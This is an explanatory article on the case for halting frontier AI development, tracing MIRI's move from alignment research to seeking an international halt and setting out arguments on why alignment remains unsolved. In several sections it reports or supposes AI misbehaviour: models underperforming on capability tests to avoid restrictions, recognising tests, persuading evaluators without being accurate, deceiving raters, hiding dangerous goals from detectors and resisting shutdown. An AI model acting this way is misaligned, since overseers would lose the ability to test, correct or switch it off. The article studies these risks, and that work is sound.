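# Halting AI development because no safety technique is known to suffice

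## Two different reasons for turning to AI governance

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, international agreements and company policies meant to steer how artificial intelligence is developed and used. Much of it deals with familiar harms such as fraud and discrimination. Some of it deals with the risk that AI systems far more capable than today's will kill or permanently disempower humanity, either through misuse or because nobody can control them.

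People who worry about catastrophe turn to AI governance for two different reasons. Some think that good safety practices exist but developers skip them because they lack time or money, or because no law requires them. They want governments to make developers comply. Others think that no known technique would make a much more capable AI safe, so disaster would follow even if every developer complied fully. They want to stop developing such systems until somebody knows more. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit with a long record of technical research on AI safety, moved to this second position in 2023. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI explained that it had become less hopeful about finding a technical solution in time and relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments.

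### Alignment, superintelligence and safety practices

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, and when it misbehaves they can look for the faulty line. General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents, come out of an automated training process instead. The process adjusts a vast quantity of numbers, the model's weights, until its outputs score well on some measure. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour down. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that nobody can say with any certainty how such a model would act in situations that differ from its training. (Their paper is a draft treaty with commentary, from MIRI's technical governance team.)

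Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend, including in situations that its training did not cover. Those situations account for much of the difficulty. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with more than 100 expert contributors, describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin. During training the coin always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old location. Its behaviour in training had looked perfect because getting the coin and going to that spot required the same moves, so the researchers could distinguish the two goals only by changing the situation.

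Misalignment can also come from how a model's answers are scored. In another experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback made a model better at convincing human evaluators that its answers were correct, but didn't make the answers more accurate.

Superintelligence is AI much more capable than humans at all, or nearly all, cognitive tasks. It would surpass people in engineering, persuasion, military planning and AI research by the kind of margin that chess programs have only in chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) need only equal or surpass human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues fear superintelligence most, but they expect AGI to come first and worry that an AGI able to do AI research could lead to superintelligence much sooner. Their draft therefore aims to stop development well before superintelligence, while AGI that can do AI research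 does not yet exist.

A safety practice is a measure that developers can apply now. In red-teaming, for example, testers act as adversaries and try to get a model to produce harmful output, such as weapons instructions, so that the developer can fix the weakness before release. Other practices include testing for dangerous capabilities, monitoring models in use, securing the weights against theft, and reporting incidents. None of these practices proves that a model is safe. Bengio and colleagues caution that a red team's failure to find problems does not show that the risk is low, particularly if the team had little access or money.

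### Halt, conditional pause and ordinary regulation

Here, a halt means stopping the development of more capable general AI, with no end date fixed in advance. MIRI's draft treaty is a detailed example. It would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that make up training. A legal limit of this kind is called a compute threshold. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), developers had by 2025 trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit, starting with GPT-4. The limit is therefore below the compute already used to train frontier models. People could keep using existing models, but developers would have to stop making stronger ones.

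A halt with no fixed end date need not be permanent. MIRI holds that never building smarter-than-human systems would be a tragedy, and wants them built once people know how to do it safely. A halt's exit condition is what must be true before it may end. Some 68,000 people had signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, according to *From Slaves to Synths* (2026), an article on AI and legal personality. The statement's two exit conditions are "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

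A conditional pause begins only when a stated danger sign appears or a stated safeguard is missing. For example, a developer might promise that if tests show its newest model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, it will train nothing stronger until it has matching protections. Such promises are the core of what some companies call a responsible scaling policy (RSP), which ties a developer's further development or release to safeguards in proportion to measured capabilities. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that new models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, and released the models with additional safeguards. So a danger sign need not trigger a pause if the developer believes it already has the matching safeguard.

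Ordinary regulation lets AI development continue but attaches duties to it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires an assessment of how certain high-risk AI systems would affect fundamental rights. Licensing schemes and transparency rules are also ordinary regulation, although a licensing authority that refused every application would in effect halt development.

The difference matters in practice when nobody can tell whether the next system is dangerous. Development continues under a reporting duty, and usually under a conditional pause too, unless the terms count an inconclusive test as a danger sign. Under a halt, development stays stopped because of the uncertainty. MIRI also makes a lesser request, which it calls an "off-switch". It says governments and companies should build the legal and technical means to halt AI development quickly if they later decide to. A government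 could want an off-switch without having decided whether to halt.

### The adoption gap and the knowledge gap

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose contributors include Chinese and foreign companies, universities and safety institutes, clearly states the view that known practices need enforcing. Where consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, it calls for tests for dangerous capabilities and red-teaming before deployment, thresholds set in advance, and the option of shutting a system down. It also assesses how well prepared 24 countries are, using 22 indicators. On some of these, including the reporting of incidents and near misses, fewer than 30% of the countries had relatively stable arrangements. This is evidence that governments have work left to do, but it does not measure how far developers apply the practices themselves.

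Scher and colleagues have a different concern, which is that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. If they are right, even a diligent regulator can't write the requirement a licence needs, one that separates safe systems from unsafe ones. The regulator can still enforce other rules, but obeying them won't make a superintelligence safe.

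A small model makes the disagreement easier to see. It is an illustration devised for this purpose; neither the formula nor the numbers come from any of the works cited. Let

- *p* be the chance of catastrophe if developers used no safety practices at all,
- *e* be the share of that risk that the best known practices would remove if every developer applied them fully,
- *a* be the share of those practices that developers now apply.

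Assume that partial application gives a proportional part of the benefit. Present practice then removes a share *ae* of the original risk, and what remains is

risk = *p*(1 − *ae*).

Full enforcement (*a* = 1) can lower the risk only to *p*(1 − *e*). This is the **knowledge gap**, the shortfall in safety that would remain if every known practice were fully applied. Today's risk, *p*(1 − *ae*), exceeds this by *pe*(1 − *a*). That difference is the **adoption gap**, the shortfall that exists because known practices are not fully applied.

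With *p* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.4, we can compare someone who thinks highly of existing practices with someone who does not.

| | Risk now | Risk under full enforcement | Adoption gap | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| *e* = 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.45 |

When *e* is 0.9, enforcement removes about five sixths of the present risk, and a government that neglected it would be reckless. When *e* is 0.1, the same laws, inspectors and fines remove only about a sixteenth. The two people agree on how dangerous unprotected AI is and how lax developers are, but they ask governments for different things because they disagree about how well the practices work.

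The adoption gap is larger when *e* exceeds 1/(2 − *a*), or 0.625 when *a* = 0.4. This condition does not depend on *p*, so two people who put the danger at 5% and 90% should still agree on which gap is larger if they agree about *e* and *a*. The dispute between enforcing and halting is therefore largely about *e*. The knowledge-gap premise, that no technique known today is enough to make superintelligence safe, means that *e* is too low for superintelligence.

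There is some sign that advocates see their own position this way. In the comments on MIRI's 2024 strategy update, one commenter was comfortable relying on the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time, and said they would be much less keen on government intervention without it. This premise is a little stronger than the claim that *e* is low today, because it also includes the claim that research won't raise *e* before somebody builds a superintelligence.

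Scher and colleagues, however, consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. With *p* at 0.5, full enforcement gets the risk below 10% only if *e* is above 0.8. Someone with an even stricter standard could still favour a halt because of the 0.05 risk that remains after enforcement in the table's upper row. The choice also depends on how much risk people will accept and on the downsides of a halt, and weighing these requires adding a term for the halt to the model.

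Both gaps probably exist at once, judging by the evidence that Bengio and colleagues assemble. They judge current risk management techniques to be improving but insufficient, which points to a knowledge gap. They also find that most risk management initiatives remain voluntary, so an adoption gap could easily exist too. A person can consistently want incident reporting made compulsory next year while thinking that it will not protect anyone from a superintelligence.

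Outsiders confuse the two positions partly because both lead to governance work and call for international cooperation and ways for parties to an agreement to verify each other's compliance. But the World Internet Conference wants development to continue while countries coordinate their safety evaluations, check whether companies honour their safety commitments and share incident reports. MIRI wants the United States and China to lead a coalition that forbids large training runs, tracks the specialised chips they need and restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer. In its communications strategy, MIRI says that only a worldwide shutdown of frontier development will prevent the destruction of humanity. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) considers a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction "extremely likely" unless governments act together to stop work at the frontier.

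### Limits of the model

Nobody has measured *e*. Bengio and colleagues find that evidence on how well risk management practices work in practice remains limited, partly because of a lack of incident reporting and monitoring. *a* is uncertain for the same reason, since it depends on how consistently developers apply those practices. The 0.9 and 0.1 above are positions in an argument rather than measured values. Experts also disagree about *p*. Some think extinction through loss of control is plausible, while others think that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first.

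The value of *e* could also rise as research improves the practices, or fall as systems grow more capable, because some practices depend on the system being too weak to defeat them. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling a test from real use. In some laboratory experiments, models that had been told that high scores on a capability test would lead to restrictions scored lower than usual. Nobody knows how far this pattern extends, but a test is less useful if a model can recognise it and underperform on it. In the risk model, a fall in *e* can cancel much of the benefit of regulation. If governments raised *a* from 0.4 to 0.7 while *e* fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the risk would go from 0.32 to 0.325.

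The formula also treats *a* and *e* as independent, which understates the value of enforcement. Compulsory incident reporting would raise *a* directly, and *e* might rise too because the reports would show which practices work. However, the formula probably overstates the value of enforcement by assuming that benefit is proportional to compliance. If one careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, near-universal compliance may still leave a substantial risk.

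Using a single *e* is perhaps the most serious simplification. A catastrophe could come from a terrorist with a chatbot's help or from a superintelligence with goals of its own, and a filter that blocks most requests for weapons instructions may do nothing to stop the superintelligence. Two people could also agree on how well today's practices handle today's models and still disagree widely about *e* for a system that does not exist yet. The knowledge-gap premise is about *e* for that future system, which nobody can test in advance.

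## How MIRI moved from alignment research to seeking a halt

MIRI regarded the safety of superintelligence as an unsolved problem for about twenty years before it asked governments to stop AI development. For most of that time, it accepted something close to the knowledge-gap premise and concluded that somebody should do the safety research. It called for a halt only after it changed its mind about how fast that research would go and how governments and the public would respond.

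### The research years, 2000 to 2020

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong once he looked into it, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012, it mostly built communities of people who wanted to reason better and to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster).

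In 2013 MIRI made Agent Foundations its main work, a body of theory, closer to logic than to programming, about how an idealised agent reasons and chooses. One example, which appears in MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), is Andrew Critch's theorem about programs that can read each other's source code before they play a game in which each gains by betraying the other. Two such programs can cooperate if each can prove that the other will, and Critch showed that this can work even with limited time to search for a proof. Nate Soares (2015), then MIRI's executive director, described the organisation as working on "technical obstacles" to beneficial smarter-than-human AI. That summer 263 donors gave it $631,957 in its largest fundraiser up to then.

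In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to a new programme that involved much more engineering. The part that most excited Soares was an unpublished attempt to find practical foundations for AI that would make systems easier to align and would not depend on gradient descent, the standard method of training today's models by adjusting their weights. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus, and he was unsure why it had failed.

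MIRI responded by looking for another technique rather than calling for a halt. In that month's newsletter, staff wrote that they would look for new approaches with better odds of solving the alignment problem. They believed that no known technique was sufficient, and their own best attempt had just failed.

The failure of MIRI's own research is also weaker evidence about alignment than it may seem. One organisation tried one approach, largely in private, so outsiders could not check how far it had got or what had stopped it. Because the researchers were trying to avoid gradient descent, their failure is little evidence about whether others could align a system trained with it. MIRI's pessimism rests more on its view that the rest of the field was mostly working on topics other than the core difficulties or assuming those difficulties away.

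### Regrouping, and the TIME article

For the next two years MIRI had no main plan. Senior staff looked for one, debated with other people who worked on extinction risk, and wrote up their background views, most famously in Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin", a long list of reasons to expect disaster. MIRI made no effort to expand the Agent Foundations team, which stayed the same size. Yearly spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020, when the team was at its largest, to $5.4 million in 2022, according to MIRI (2025). In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't see "a way out through hard work alone". Soares later said in MIRI's leadership announcement that morale had been low in those years and that he had seen few hopeful paths.

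The mood changed in early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Yudkowsky gave a podcast interview in February, and in March he published an article in TIME magazine titled "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, enforced by an international agreement, and presented this as the minimum that would keep the world from destroying itself. The article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week, and Harlan Stewart recalled in MIRI's April 2024 newsletter that it prompted some concerned questions at a White House press briefing.

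Much of the argument about the article was over Yudkowsky's statement that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In MIRI's discussion thread of October 2023, a reader suggested that the wording had made the point easier to mock. A staff member who had helped edit the draft agreed to call the wording a mistake, because nobody had foreseen how people would take it and the editors could have made the meaning clearer. The staff member did not withdraw the view that states would have to enforce a moratorium.

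MIRI reorganised over the same months. Malo Bourgon, its longest-serving employee after Yudkowsky, started running the organisation on a trial basis in February 2023, before the TIME article, and formally became chief executive in June. Soares became president and Yudkowsky chaired the board. MIRI announced these changes in October, along with the appointments of Lisa Thiergart as research manager and Gretta Duleba as communications manager. Soares thought Bourgon was better placed than he was to use the "new social and political possibilities" that wider awareness of AI had created. Technical research continued, but the three leaders disagreed about which directions were most promising, so the board gave each a separate budget to fund the work he preferred.

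### The two beliefs that changed

Bourgon explained the reasoning in the January 2024 update. Until shortly before then, MIRI had put much more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement. Nobody had made much technical progress, but an agreement would so obviously be difficult to reach and enforce. MIRI then lost hope that anybody would find a technical solution in time, and the moderate success of its public communication made it more hopeful about that approach.

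MIRI made the first change partly because of how little time seemed to be left. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, were more impressive than some MIRI staff had expected, and made it seem more plausible to them that developers could reach a world-destroying AGI with few or no further algorithmic advances. In the autumn of 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers on when AGI would arrive, using a definition from the forecasting site Metaculus. The median answer was 9 years and the mean 14.6. A majority expected AGI in under ten years, but one answer of 52 years raised the mean. The 2017 programme had taken more than three years to fail, so at that pace nine years would leave time for two or three more attempts.

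This is a small poll of people who work in one place and share many assumptions, so it is better evidence of why MIRI changed course than of when AGI will come. Short timelines are a problem for slow diplomacy as well as slow research. In *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), an interview with the Brazilian magazine Exame, Soares says he doesn't think there are decades to negotiate, but he points out that international agreements often come together quickly in a crisis.

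MIRI's evidence for the second belief was the public reaction of 2023. Policymakers and non-specialists took the idea of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, spoke publicly about the danger, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked it with pandemics and nuclear war. Late that year Bourgon was one of sixteen people at a US Senate forum. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened it by asking the guests for their probability of doomsday. *Written statement* (Bourgon, 2023) still introduced MIRI to the senators as an organisation that studies the technical challenges of making smarter-than-human AI safe.

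All of this shows attention, which falls well short of a willingness to stop a valuable industry. MIRI itself thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but it thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. Because the argument compares unlikely plans, small changes in their estimated chances can reverse its conclusion. In a made-up example, someone who gives research a 10% chance of success and an international halt a 1% chance will favour research. If those estimates change to 3% and 5%, the same person will favour the halt while still expecting disaster.

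MIRI thought *e*, the share of the risk that known practices would remove in the model above, was low both before and after 2023. It changed its forecast of whether research would raise *e* in time, and its estimate of whether governments would act, which the model leaves out. So a person can fully accept MIRI's knowledge-gap premise and still think it should have stayed with research, if they are more hopeful than MIRI about the next decade of alignment work or less hopeful about governments.

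### Three objectives and a fallback

The update gave MIRI three objectives. The policy objective was to increase the chance that the major governments would agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until human understanding had changed drastically and people could keep such systems out of malicious or careless hands. The communications objective was to explain the danger to a broad audience, which MIRI saw as support for the policy objective. The research objective was to keep funding a range of projects, including technical alignment. Bourgon wrote that policy and communications would probably take priority over research from then on.

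Besides doubting that research would move fast enough, two of the three leaders, Soares and Yudkowsky, believed that people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence and should work on enhancing human cognition first. Others at MIRI were more hopeful about alignment research, which helps to explain why it stayed on the list.

MIRI said that if governments were not ready to impose a moratorium, the best aim would be the off switch, which would let policymakers later shut down a single dangerous project or the whole field. Bourgon argued for starting early because advocates could set precedents and prepare policies even if officials rejected the case for a halt. Governments could then build on that work after a major AI disaster that fell short of extinction.

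An off switch is easier to ask for than a halt, but it does much less. Building one doesn't stop anyone from developing AI, and it helps only if somebody recognises the danger and uses it in time. MIRI's communications strategy, published a few months later, put the worldwide shutdown first, but MIRI continued to present the off switch as a fallback. Harlan Stewart, in *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), listed the case for an off switch next to the case for an urgent shutdown.

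By 2025 MIRI had combined the two requests into one plan. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), its governance researchers compared four scenarios. In the first, one country tries to gain unilateral control over AI development worldwide. In the second, governments regulate lightly, much as they do now. In the third, countries hold each other back with threats of sabotage. The researchers judged the fourth, Off Switch and Halt, to be the only one without an unacceptable risk of catastrophic harm.

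### Objections inside and outside MIRI

MIRI's update included a footnote in which its research manager, Thiergart, disagreed. She accepted that a push on communications and policy could help in the short term, but thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term. She wanted more staff for empirical research and more technical work to support regulation, including safety standards. Regulators did not yet know how to use metrics to regulate scientifically, and she thought solving this should be a priority for at least the next year or two.

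Thiergart also disagreed with MIRI about the audience. MIRI planned to reach the public, largely with philosophical arguments. She thought strong technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, were scarcer and should be aimed at governments' scientific advisers, regulators and decision-makers in AI companies. Over the next one to three years, she expected more from influencing the companies and building a research consensus than from hoping for substantial regulation.

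Thiergart's footnote exposes a gap in the argument from two long shots. Bourgon compared how likely each route was to save the world, but an organisation deciding how to use its staff also has to consider how much difference those people would make on each route. If a halt is twice as likely to work as a technical solution, but MIRI's researchers are ten times better at research than at politics, they may still do more good by continuing their research. Thiergart's remarks about standards also bring her closer to people who want to improve and enforce safety practices, though she didn't say such practices would be enough for superintelligence.

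Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible, raised the same problem in the MIRI thread, though many were pleased with the change. One called it rational, timely and humble, and said he had hoped for it for a while. But he wondered whether people hired for technical knowledge and optimism about alignment could do work that needs very different skills. Another asked how confident MIRI was that a foundational research organisation could make a difference in policy. A harsher critic predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and dissuade people from technical research, and so do more harm than good.

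MIRI's staff shared some of these doubts. In the MIRI thread of October 2023, one of them described direct talks with policymakers as "pretty far outside of our area of expertise". The law was also an obstacle, because MIRI is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which limits how much of its budget, including staff time, it can spend on policy work. The staff planned to advise allied groups such as the Center for AI Policy instead of starting a policy division. A commenter replied that MIRI could easily set up a sister organisation under a different section of the code.

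### What MIRI became, 2024 to late 2026

MIRI's governance work began with research. In April 2024 Stewart announced a new technical AI governance team. Its only members were Thiergart and Peter Barnett, and it planned to grow to five to eight people by the end of the year. Its first tasks, which were fairly close to what Thiergart had wanted, were to identify the limits of responsible scaling policies, study possible amendments and alternative safety standards, and answer requests for comment from standards bodies and governments.

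The Technical Governance Team, as MIRI now calls it, has since shifted its work towards a halt. In 2025 it drafted a treaty and then a fuller international agreement. MIRI conceded in its fundraising appeal that December that the team had worked mainly on high-level questions and was only starting on concrete ones, such as which laws politicians would need to pass first if they wanted to monitor chips. The team also continued to work on ordinary regulation. In 2024 and 2025 it took part in the working groups for the EU AI Act's code of practice, where it tried to make the rules more relevant to misaligned advanced AI. In 2026 a workshop on technical governance at a leading machine-learning conference accepted six of the team's papers.

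By December 2025, MIRI had reduced its in-house technical alignment research to "a small amount" and had two teams, one for communications and one for governance. The communications team had roughly seven full-time staff, including Soares and Yudkowsky. MIRI's median budget for 2026 was about $8 million, up from about $7.1 million spent in 2025. The 2026 budget included $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research, which covered most of the governance work. MIRI still spends about as much as it did when it focused on alignment research.

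At the end of 2024 MIRI had $16 million in reserve but didn't know how many of the donors who had paid for alignment research would pay for communications and policy. A year later it ran its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million, and raised a little over half of that: $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching funds. Larger gifts followed in 2026, and MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* now lists an anonymous cryptocurrency investor, who first appears in that year, among its biggest contributors. The fundraiser suggests that small donors alone would not pay for the expansion MIRI wanted, though it is hard to say how much of the shortfall was due to the new strategy and how much to an ambitious target.

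The critics who doubted that MIRI could reach politicians now look partly wrong. Soares and Yudkowsky's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, became a New York Times bestseller, and MIRI reports that several members of Congress said it had influenced their thinking. In the autumn of 2026 the blogger thezvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, credited the book with persuading Representative Greg Casar. He also quoted Soares as saying that he had recently arranged to meet one representative in Washington, and about six members came through, with questions such as how much time was left. By then AI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned with a public warning. Those events may have done more than MIRI's campaign to bring the members to the meeting, although Bourgon had argued for early groundwork on the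 assumption that an alarming incident might occur.

Influence on policy is harder to find. At a forum in April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants an international treaty, said that the Senate had not seriously discussed the threat. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), its June newsletter, mentions an opinion piece in The Hill in favour of a global halt led by the US government, and a new daily news service on AI. The service also covers jobs and privacy, in the hope that readers who come for those subjects will listen to MIRI on extinction. MIRI reported that in the same month Anthropic supported having a way to slow or temporarily stop frontier work so that society and alignment research could catch up. That position is close to MIRI's fallback but well short of its main aim. MIRI responded by urging supporters to ask their representatives for an international halt.

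MIRI's stated position has become simpler over these years. In 2025 MIRI wrote on its website that its efforts had "failed to prevent the current emergency" and that the only reasonable response was to stop AI development altogether until somebody solves alignment. By August 2026 its home page called for delaying superintelligence "for as long as necessary". Later that year Scher wrote a new statement of MIRI's position, which Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on its behalf. Scher opens it by observing that the policy world has only recently become aware of a danger MIRI has warned of for more than two decades.

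Soares still thinks AI companies' safety teams do some good. He told Exame that they are like alchemists who install extractor fans in the laboratory, which helps but does not make the potion of immortality work.

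## What the argument says nobody knows how to do

The knowledge-gap premise, that no technique known today is enough to make superintelligence safe, can mean at least three things. The *inadequacy claim* is that every existing technique would fail on a superintelligence. The *uncertainty claim* is that an existing technique might work, but nobody knows of one that would. The *unverifiability claim* is that nobody could show that a technique would work before the superintelligence exists, and by then a mistake could be fatal.

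The inadequacy claim implies the uncertainty claim, because nobody can know that a technique works if it doesn't. The reverse doesn't follow. A skydiver using a parachute packed by a stranger may have a good one but not know it before the jump. In the risk model above, people who make the inadequacy claim think that *e*, the share of the risk that known practices would remove, is close to zero for a superintelligence. People who make only the uncertainty claim might guess that *e* is high, but they think nobody has good enough grounds to risk the world on that guess. The unverifiability claim is that no experiment on weaker systems would reveal *e* for a much stronger one.

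### Who makes which claim

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*). On *Aligned to whom?*, a page of the book's website, they say the question of whose values an AI should have is moot because humanity "isn't able to get any particular goals into an AI".

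The case for MIRI's draft treaty relies on a much weaker claim, that success at alignment is "far from guaranteed". Scher and colleagues offer some intuitions for this, but say they are not fully defending the view that alignment is too hard to solve in time. The weaker claim is enough for their purposes because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. They also forecast that developers are not on track to solve alignment before building a superintelligence.

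Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" (2022), which MIRI hosts on its website, combines the inadequacy claim with a limited form of the unverifiability claim. He would accept a powerful AGI that did a world-changing piece of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thinks present techniques are not on course to achieve even that. The objection that no technology is perfectly safe therefore does not answer his argument.

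Yudkowsky also denies that alignment is impossible. He thinks that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that work, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares this with the history of activation functions, the formulas that determine how each unit in a neural network responds to its input. For decades most researchers used sigmoids, which are fragile and work badly in networks with many layers, before the field found and adopted a much better and very simple formula, max(*x*, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. So his view allows that people could know in advance that a design is safe, but he thinks they lack the understanding and can't make up for it by trial and error on the dangerous system itself.

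### Giving a trained network a chosen goal

The coin experiment is one case of a general problem. A training score depends only on what the model does, and quite different goals can lead to the same actions. Suppose that goals *g* and *h* recommend the same action in every situation in the training set. Write *L* for the loss, the number that training reduces. Then

*L*(*g*) = *L*(*h*),

and the score gives no reason to prefer one goal to the other.

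The same ambiguity arises when people train a chatbot on their approval. During training, "the human is happy" and "the human pressed the thumbs-up button" may always occur together. A model whose goal is the button press would then get the same score as one whose goal is the person's happiness, and neither goal is obviously simpler for a network to learn. Which one the model ends up with depends on the inductive bias of training, meaning its tendency to reach some solutions sooner than others. Nobody can yet choose that outcome. Scher and colleagues likewise say that no one can edit a finished model's weights by hand to give it a particular goal.

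Yudkowsky's main evidence that the wrong goal is likely comes from evolution. Natural selection optimised human ancestors very strictly for one thing, spreading their genes, but it didn't produce people who want that, and they invented contraception once they had the technology. He regards human evolution as the only known case of an optimisation process producing general intelligence. The book's fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", covers, among other questions, why training would not remove an AI's unwanted desires as a disadvantage, according to *Resources for Chapter 4* on the book's website. Training can remove a desire only if it affects the model's behaviour during training.

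Yudkowsky thinks better scoring won't fully solve this, because the people who give the scores make systematic errors. A model that learns exactly what its raters reward also learns their mistakes. A powerful enough system could earn the highest possible score by deceiving the raters or taking control of the scoring.

He also argues that a goal is harder to correct than a belief. A model with false beliefs about steel will design bridges that fall down, so training on bridge design will push it towards the truth. But a wrong goal that fits all the training cases causes no failure for training to correct. He concludes that a system's capabilities will carry over to new situations further than its alignment will, which is perhaps the most important step in his argument. If alignment carried over as far, a model that behaved well during training would go on behaving well as it grew more powerful.

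Corrigibility, a willingness to let people correct the system or switch it off, might be an easier target. But an agent can't achieve most goals once it is off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to resist. MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would accept shutdown without seeking it. Yudkowsky compares training for corrigibility to teaching a system arithmetic while insisting that 222 + 222 = 555. The exception might hold on the training problems, but he expects it to break on new ones. However, MIRI was studying idealised agents that pursue a goal with perfect consistency. A trained network may be much less consistent, which might make a habit of accepting correction easier to preserve.

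### Reading the goal a network already has

If developers could inspect a trained network and identify its goal, they would not need to choose the goal in advance. They could discard networks with bad goals and train again. Scher and colleagues accept that researchers can sometimes find features in the weights that correspond to certain inputs or outputs, and can activate those features. Researchers still can't interpret the rest of the network. Yudkowsky complains that the available pictures of a network's activity don't show what matters, which is whether the system is planning to kill anyone.

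Partial success at detecting dangerous goals would still leave developers with dangerous networks they couldn't identify. Suppose 100 of 200 candidate networks have dangerous goals, and a detector flags 90 of those and none of the safe ones. Discarding every flagged network leaves 100 safe ones and 10 dangerous ones, which lowers the chance of picking a dangerous one from 50% to about 9%, but running the detector again won't find the remaining ten. If the developers instead train each flagged network until the flag disappears, some of that training will remove dangerous goals and some will only make them harder to detect, and the developers can't use the detector to tell how often each happened. Yudkowsky makes this argument in general terms, without the numbers.

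Developers with a perfect detector could learn that a system was plotting against them and still not know how to build an equally powerful one that wasn't. Developers also can't simply ask a system whether it is plotting, because an AI that understands its situation can choose its answers to influence the people who read them.

### Trusting tests once correction is impossible

Yudkowsky thinks nearly all the danger comes from what he calls the "first critical try". Developers can learn a great deal from the failures of weak systems, but at some level of capability a misaligned system could kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from the failure. The training that makes such a system safe must therefore take place below that level and still work in the conditions above it. He thinks people could probably solve the problem in a hundred years with unlimited retries.

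Ordinary testing relies on the test resembling the conditions of use, but no safe test can include the most important condition, a real opportunity for the model to overpower its operators. A much more capable model might have that opportunity, and would then face a choice that no previous version had faced. Researchers could simulate that choice for a weaker model and train it to choose well, but Yudkowsky expects this to produce a narrow fix that would stop working in a superintelligence.

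Bayes' rule shows how much a passed test is worth when a model might be behaving well only because it is in a test:

odds of safe after a pass = odds before × P(pass if safe) / P(pass if unsafe).

If a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before a test, and safe models always pass, the value of a pass depends on how often unsafe models pass too. If they pass one time in five, a pass raises the odds of safety to 5 to 1. If they recognise the test and pass 95% of the time, a pass raises the odds only to about 1.05 to 1, and the developers learn almost nothing. A test that is informative about this year's model can therefore be nearly worthless for its successor.

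One remedy is to deliberately produce in weaker systems the failures that future systems would have. Yudkowsky grants that this helps, but only if researchers predict all the relevant failures, reproduce them, and find solutions that still work on the future systems. Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, writing that how an AI is trained to act while young has little bearing on what it pursues once mature. That is a very strong claim. If it were only mostly true, and a third or a half of good behaviour carried over in a useful form, developers would have something to build on.

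### Predicting when dangerous capabilities will appear

Developers could at least stop in time if they knew which system would be the first dangerous one, but Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. Compute is a poor guide because researchers keep improving algorithms and data, so the same amount yields a more capable model each year. The limit that Scher and colleagues propose, 10²⁴ FLOP, is a cautious guess rather than an estimate of where the danger begins.

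Capabilities may also rise suddenly if AI takes over AI research. Scher and colleagues think this could bring superintelligence within months or a few years, and they cite independent experts whose median estimates for when AI research will be automated range from 2028 to 2033. Yudkowsky expects a sharp gain in capabilities to break many of the assumptions behind a system's safety at about the same time, which would leave its operators with several new problems and little time to solve any of them.

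This makes the first critical try worse, since developers may not know that they are making it. But someone who says that the next model will be dangerous has no better way to tell than someone who says that it won't, so the argument for a halt has to rely on how much harm being wrong could do.

### The case that AI is easy to control

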